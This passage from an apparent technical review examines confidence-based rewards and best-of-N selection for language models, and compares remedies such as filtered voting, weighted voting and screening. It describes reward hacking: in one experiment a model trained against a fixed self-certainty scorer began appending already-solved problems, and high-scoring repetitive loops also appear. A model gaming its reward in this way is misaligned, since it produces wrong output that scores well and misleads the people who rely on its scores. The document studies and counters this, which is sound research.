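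In another test, seven models were trained with the voting reward until fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that grading against the correct answers would have given. If the most common answer to each problem had never changed, it would have had to be wrong on nearly every problem from the start. More likely, the most common answers did change, because training on one problem also affects the answers to others.

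With the voting reward, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that small datasets may avoid collapse because a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Accuracy on other problems improved even when they chose 32 training problems on which the vote was almost always wrong.

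The protection may not extend to other rewards. When Jin and colleagues trained on just 279 programming problems with self-certainty as the reward, the decline was slower, but accuracy on those problems still fell from 16% to 10%.

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also takes difficulty into account. It adds a confidence term to a reward for correct answers, meant to encourage confidence on problems the model usually solves and discourage it on harder ones, where confident answers are often wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AIME 2025 compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It is unclear why, because the paper's formula for certainty has the opposite sign from its description and would reward uncertainty on easy problems.

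### What carries over to a fixed model

In the experiment most relevant to selection, Zhao and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and trained a model to produce answers that scored highly on the original model's self-certainty. Around step 100, the model began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly got much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the model, training stayed stable over the same period.

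This experiment shows that self-certainty can give high scores to bad outputs, which matters for best-of-N selection because it also uses a fixed scorer. The experiment doesn't show how often the original model would produce such outputs. They may not be very rare, since the researchers noticed that even before any training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved a problem and went straight on to an unrelated one. Nobody seems to have checked whether best-of-64 selection would choose those outputs.

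The number of training steps before a collapse is a poor guide to the number of samples at which selection would start to fail. Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model that initially gives a common wrong answer 80% of the time, the correct answer 19% of the time and a rare wrong answer 1% of the time. The common wrong answer has the lowest confidence and the rare one has the highest. Training on confidence raises the chance of a correct answer from 19% to a peak of 52%, then lowers it towards zero.

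Best-of-N selection from the untrained toy model returns the correct answer when the samples include it but not the rare wrong answer. The probability of this is $0.99^N-0.80^N$:

| Number of samples | Chance of returning the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Training on the scores and selecting by them both eventually favour the rare wrong answer, but selection does much better before then. Training depends on the size of each score, so the rare answer gains probability fastest. By the time the correct answer reaches its peak, the rare answer's probability has risen from 1% to 24%. Selection uses only the order of the scores, and with 15 samples it returns the rare answer 14% of the time.

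A collapse to zero accuracy in training therefore doesn't mean that accuracy would also fall to zero when selecting from the original model at any practical N. The bad outputs might be so improbable at first that even 10,000 samples would rarely include one. The safety of small training sets doesn't apply to selection either, because selection never updates the model, so answering 32 questions is no safer than answering 17,000.

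Training on confidence can also change how useful the scores are for later selection. Jin and colleagues found that it raised confidence in both correct and wrong programs, so the scores separated the two less well than after training on real tests. On MATH-500, however, Zhao and colleagues found that the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones better after training with INTUITOR than after training on correct answers. Jin and colleagues tested their model at step 105, when its responses had already collapsed, which may explain the disagreement. Both comparisons pool answers to different questions, so they don't establish which model would be better for selection.

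## Remedies and how far they go

Best-of-N selection takes its answer from a single output, so one misleading score can make the answer wrong. Most remedies reduce this dependence by taking a vote among several confident samples, favoring high scores less strongly, or drawing fewer samples. Others remove bad outputs before selection. None of these remedies adds information about which answer is correct, and this limitation matters most when the model confidently repeats an error.

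### Voting among the most confident samples

DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*, discards low-confidence samples and lets the rest vote. It starts with a confidence value for each position $i$ in an output, using the $k$ likeliest tokens there:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

This value is high when the runners-up are very improbable, and its average over the whole output is close to self-certainty.

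Averaging confidence over a long solution can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Suppose confidence drops by 2 for 1,000 tokens of a 20,000-token solution. The overall average drops by only 0.1, but the average over a 2,048-token window containing that stretch drops by about 1. DeepConf can therefore score a solution by its lowest window average, by the mean of the lowest tenth of its window averages, or by the average over its last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the top 10% or the top 90% of the samples by score, adds up the scores for each final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

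Scoring by the lowest window also gives some protection against loops. A loop can raise a solution's average confidence and fill the whole tail, but it can't raise the confidence of a weak window earlier in the solution.

The researchers tested five open reasoning models on four mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond. They stored 4,096 solutions per problem, drew 512 at random for each vote, and repeated this 64 times. A few of the results show how much the outcome varies:

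| Model and contest | Plain voting | Top 90%, lowest window | Top 10%, lowest window | Top 10%, whole output | Top 10%, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 88.9% |
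| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 84.5% |

Keeping the most confident 90% of samples barely changes accuracy. Keeping only the top 10% can raise it by nearly 15 percentage points or lower it by more than 12. In a separate comparison on the contests, keeping the top 10% by lowest-window confidence beat plain voting in 12 of 20 settings and did worse in 8, with an average gain of 1.2 points. The researchers attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer.

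HMMT, a university-run contest for high-school students, contributes only 30 problems, so a 12-point drop is about four problems. Repeating the vote 64 times doesn't add more problems. The 99.9% is also the best result from more than twenty combinations of score and filter, so it is an optimistic figure. Weighting the votes by confidence without removing any samples left the average at 83.0% to 83.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the filter.

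DeepConf is better supported as a way to save compute. An online version generates 16 complete solutions to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later solution whose confidence over the current window of tokens falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, the strict setting cut the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 85%, with accuracy of 97.9% compared with 97.1% for voting. Sampling can also stop early when many solutions share the same error, but this loses little because further samples would mostly repeat it.

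### Why a strict filter can help or hurt

Take the earlier question where 30% of samples are correct, 45% give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered. Scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and one answer scores half a standard deviation higher than everything else. The survivors of each filter are then:

| Samples that vote | Correct | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 45% |
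| Top 90%, correct answer favoured | 32% | 44% |
| Top 10%, correct answer favoured | 50% | 32% |
| Top 10%, shared error favoured | 18% | 66% |

The strict filter makes the correct answer win on this question if the correct samples have higher confidence scores. But if 45% of samples were correct and 30% gave the same wrong answer with higher scores, the same filter would make the wrong answer win. The loose filter does not change the winner in either case, so it is safe but achieves little.

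Real models show both patterns. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the best accuracy at any sample size fell from 82.6% without a filter to 79.5% when keeping the top half and 77.9% when keeping the top tenth. With Qwen3-32B on HMMT 2025, it rose from 63.4% to 67.3% when keeping the top quarter, then fell to 64.4% when keeping the top tenth. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested cut-offs at every percentage point for Qwen3-8B with 256 samples. The best share to keep was 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% or 96%, depending on the benchmark. Choosing that share in advance requires labelled questions, so the paper proposes a filter that adapts to each question's scores.

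Whatever the cut-off, a percentage filter has an advantage over taking the top score because it doesn't become stricter as N grows. The top 10% of 5,000 samples is no more extreme than the top 10% of 50. If one sample in 1,000 is a loop with a very high score, loops make up about 1% of the samples kept by a 10% cut-off at any sample size, whereas best-of-N almost always returns a loop once N is large enough.

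### Later tests of confidence filtering

DeepConf's gains outside its original experiments are mixed. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights votes by how confidence changes over the course of a solution. This method beat plain voting by 5.4% on average and DeepConf's strict tail version by 1.7%, so DeepConf also clearly beat voting there. On WebArena-Lite, which tests models on website tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf version and 43.2% for voting, with 10 candidates per step.

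Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested DeepConf on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than those in the original study. With eight samples on grade-school mathematics, voting at temperature 1 was right 31.6% of the time, DeepConf 33.4%, and voting at temperature 0.6 41.3%. DeepConf's accuracy suggests that its samples were drawn at temperature 1. If so, lowering the temperature raised accuracy about five times as much as filtering did. Eight samples are also very few for a strict filter that keeps only the top tenth, which would be less than one sample.

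In the same comparison, accuracy with self-certainty on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 14.5% with two samples to 15.9% with four, then fell to 14.7% with eight. Most of these questions have ten options, so the model was barely better than guessing, and the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

*Adapter Thickets* (2026) comes closest to a direct test on shared errors. It compares pools of answers from one model before further training and after each of three kinds of it. The researchers used held-out questions to choose whether to keep all the samples, the top half, the top quarter or only the top one, ranked by average log-probability. With 160 votes, filtering added about half a point of accuracy in three of the pools. In the pool with the most correlated errors, it gave no overall gain, raising accuracy in 6 settings, lowering it in 6 and leaving it unchanged in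 4. Even in that pool, correct answers had a higher median score than wrong ones, so a score that was useful on average wasn't enough to make filtering help.

### Weighted voting

Taubenfeld and colleagues keep every sample but give confident ones more weight. If sample $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{c_j/T}}$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The temperature $T$ here has nothing to do with sampling. A very high $T$ gives plain voting and a very low one returns the single top-scoring sample. The researchers tuned $T$ for each model and score on a tenth of the questions.

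The tuning matters because the scores for one question are often nearly equal. With P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right, ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of 18.6 unweighted samples on average. Without the softmax step, they matched only 14.8. Asking for this judgement adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token per sample.

Weighting votes by confidence is mainly a way to save samples. At ten samples each, P(True) weights raised accuracy over plain voting by a relative 1.1%. But weights can reverse a vote. In the question where 45% of samples share an error and 30% are correct, the correct answer wins if its samples have, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of those sharing the error. If the correct answer scores half a standard deviation higher, any $T$ below about 1.2 standard deviations gives it enough weight to win, given enough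 samples. If the shared error scores higher, weighting increases its lead.

A developer can check which way a score points by measuring within-question ranking on labelled questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that this measure put their four scores in the same order as the number of samples each saved, while calibration did not. The check is worth repeating for each model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports that P(True) from Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.47 on MMLU-Pro, slightly worse than chance. The quarter of samples with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, against 35.4% for all samples. (These figures pool the questions, so the ranking within a question could be better or worse.)

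### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-N selection chooses a candidate at random, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It chooses candidate $i$, which has score $R_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R_i}$. At $\beta=0$ every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N selection.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a model that controls a robot arm, using a physics simulator with deliberate errors to score 75 candidate actions at a time. Soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when there was noise in the predicted positions of objects. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so chance could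 explain part of these gains. The best $\beta$ differed between the errors.

Existing results suggest that soft selection wouldn't reliably help when the score is summed log-probability. Weighting samples by $p(y\mid x)^\beta$ approximates the power distribution with $\alpha=1+\beta$, and Zenn and Geiping found no reliable benefit from sampling that distribution. Soft selection also can't fix a large bias towards short outputs. At $\beta=1$, the five-token refusal from the earlier example is about ten billion times as likely to be chosen as the correct solution.

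*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) chooses the answer by vote. It generates $N$ outputs once, then draws many random subsets of $m$ outputs, with replacement. The final answer of the top-scoring output in each subset counts as one vote. The subset size $m$ is either about $\sqrt{N}$ or the size at which the distribution of winners changes least from one size to the next. With 128 outputs and $m=11$, the top-scoring output overall appears in only about 8% of the subsets, so it can't decide the result alone.

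With reward models as scorers, Majority of the Bests beat best-of-N selection in 25 of 30 combinations of model, benchmark and scorer. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B and one of the reward models, best-of-128 was right 51.6% of the time, plain voting 60.7% and Majority of the Bests 62.9%. Plain voting accounted for most of the gain, and adding up the rewards for each answer also reached 62.9%. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that when the most common winner is wrong, their method is wrong nearly every time, while best-of-N selection may still be right by luck.

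They didn't test confidence scores, but the method is close to one that Kang and colleagues did test. The sample ranked $r$ from the top wins a subset with probability

$$\left(\frac{N-r+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-r}{N}\right)^m$$

For large N this is roughly proportional to $(N-r+1)^{m-1}$, the weight in Borda voting with exponent $m-1$. With 64 samples, $m=8$ corresponds to an exponent of about 7. Kang and colleagues' best exponent for self-certainty with that many samples was only 1.2, so the usual subset size may be too large for confidence scores.

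### Penalising unusual outputs

A reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and sampling more answers turns up more of that text. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of that error from each response's reward before choosing.

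With 512 samples per question, the penalty raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder mix of reasoning tasks, where the reward model failed badly, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1%, partly because it favoured responses in the required format. Yu and colleagues also describe an approach by Huang and colleagues that keeps the whole distribution of chosen outputs close to the model's own. That approach doesn't lose accuracy as samples are added, but it rarely beats best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N.

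No published work tests either approach with confidence scores. A penalty on unusual outputs might remove odd, overconfident text such as repetitive loops. It wouldn't remove a shared misconception, because the network learns what is typical from the model's own responses, where a common error is typical.

### Stopping at an estimated n*

If accuracy rises and then falls as more answers are sampled, a system could stop near the peak. Yano and colleagues try to do this without knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, their program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the program computes n*, the number of samples at which the highest score among wrong answers should reach the highest among correct ones, and stops once it has drawn that many.

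The researchers tested this stopping rule only with reward models, where it mostly saved compute. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and up to 8,192 samples, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy at 39%. On the problems the researchers class as reward hacking, accuracy was 9% with the rule and 5% without it. Accuracy on these problems had been 16% at 32 samples, so the rule stopped sampling much too late to prevent most of the loss. This fits the earlier calculation, in which n* was far beyond the actual peak.

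The program's bigger weakness is that it assumes the higher-scoring group is correct. Suppose half of the samples share an error, and its scores average 0.5 higher than those of the correct answers. The standard deviation is 1 for the error's scores and 1.2 for the correct answers' scores. Even if the program estimates these numbers perfectly, it treats the error as the correct answer, computes an n* of about 23 and stops at its minimum of 32 samples. Selection is then right about 43% of the time. Continuing to 1,000 samples would have raised this to 57%, and 10,000 to 69%. If the error's scores also had the wider spread, the program would never stop, and accuracy would keep falling.

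Yano and colleagues found that their reward models scored wrong answers at least as high as correct ones, on average, in 11% of cases. Stopping could do harm in only 1.4% of cases, because harm also requires the correct answers' scores to be more widely spread. With confidence scores, wrong answers would probably match or beat correct ones on average much more often. Zenn and Geiping found that correlations between log-probability and correctness were centred on zero for answers to the same prompt, which suggests that wrong answers score higher on a large share of questions.

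### Screening out degenerate outputs

Empty, unfinished and looping outputs are easier to remedy, because a program can detect many of them without being given the correct answer. It can require an end token and a final answer, reject outputs below a minimum length, and count repeated phrases. Pipis and colleagues' test for loops would work as a filter.

If a screen misses even a few bad outputs, one becomes more likely to get through as more samples are drawn. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a high-scoring loop and the screen catches 99% of them. The chance that a loop gets through in 1,000 samples falls from 63% to 1%, but with 100,000 samples it is 63% again. A stricter screen catches more loops but also removes some legitimate text, such as tables and code with many similar lines.

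Fluent errors pass any such screen, and Kang and colleagues' filter for missing answers didn't prevent the fall in accuracy on MATH. Screening is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort.

### Checks from outside the generator

A model could produce the same pattern for two questions, with answer X in 45% of samples, answer Y in 30%, and the same distributions of confidence scores. If X is correct for one question and wrong for the other, any rule that uses only the samples and their scores must fail on at least one of them, because it treats both identically. Labelled data can show which pattern is more often right, but it can't distinguish these two questions.

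Khattar and colleagues found the same limit in their robot experiments. They counted the decisions in which the faulty simulator predicted that an unsafe action would be safe, and the count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule that relies on the simulator's own predictions could remove these errors, but replacing the simulator could. On one task, placing a frying pan, the robot almost never succeeded with the noisy simulator but always did with an accurate one.

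Running a program is the most familiar outside check for language models. For Codex, choosing programs that passed the unit tests would have solved far more problems than choosing by confidence. But the tests have to be good. If 1% of programs are correct and 1% of the wrong ones also pass, about half of the passing programs are wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. A proof assistant is stricter because it checks every step of a formal proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

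Most questions allow neither, so the checker has to be another model. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the example with 30% correct answers and a 45% shared error, 79% of the accepted samples would then be correct. But if the second model has the same misconception and accepts that error 90% of the time, the error makes up 58% of the accepted samples. Two models trained on much of the same text could easily share a misconception, so choosing a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee independent errors.

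Pooling answers from separately trained versions of a model may still help. In *Adapter Thickets*, pooling answers from several separately trained sets of added weights beat training a single set by 3.3 points under plain voting. Using a model to judge the candidates can help too, though it can also introduce mistakes. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, a model that compared the candidate actions scored 27.4% on one benchmark, against at most 24.7% for DeepConf. It helped most on steps where the candidates disagreed, but where they agreed it sometimes overruled a correct choice.

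### The remedies compared

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme score decides the answer | Filtered voting | *Deep Think with Confidence*: the strict filter gained in 12 of 20 settings and lost in 8 | Favours confident shared errors; needs comparable answers |
| One extreme score decides the answer | Bootstrapped selection | Rakhsha and colleagues: beat best-of-N selection in 25 of 30 setups, with reward models only | Fails when the most common winner is wrong |
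| The top score overestimates quality | Soft selection | Khattar and colleagues: modest gains with a faulty simulator | No single setting works best |
| Unusual outputs score too high | Penalty for unfamiliar text | Yu and colleagues: large gains at 512 samples, with reward models only | Common errors look familiar |
| Too many samples | Stopping at an estimated n* | Yano and colleagues: fewer samples at similar accuracy, with reward models only | Assumes the higher-scoring group is correct |
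| The score ranks answers poorly | Testing scores on labelled questions, then weighting votes | Taubenfeld and colleagues: 10 weighted samples matched 18.6 plain votes | Needs labels and a fresh check for each model |
| Empty, unfinished or looping outputs | Screening | Follows from the definitions; no accuracy curve with and without it | Rare misses return at large N; fluent errors pass |
| Shared misconception | Tests, proof checking or a different model | Codex: 77.5% with unit tests, 44.5% with confidence | Many questions have no check; models can share errors |
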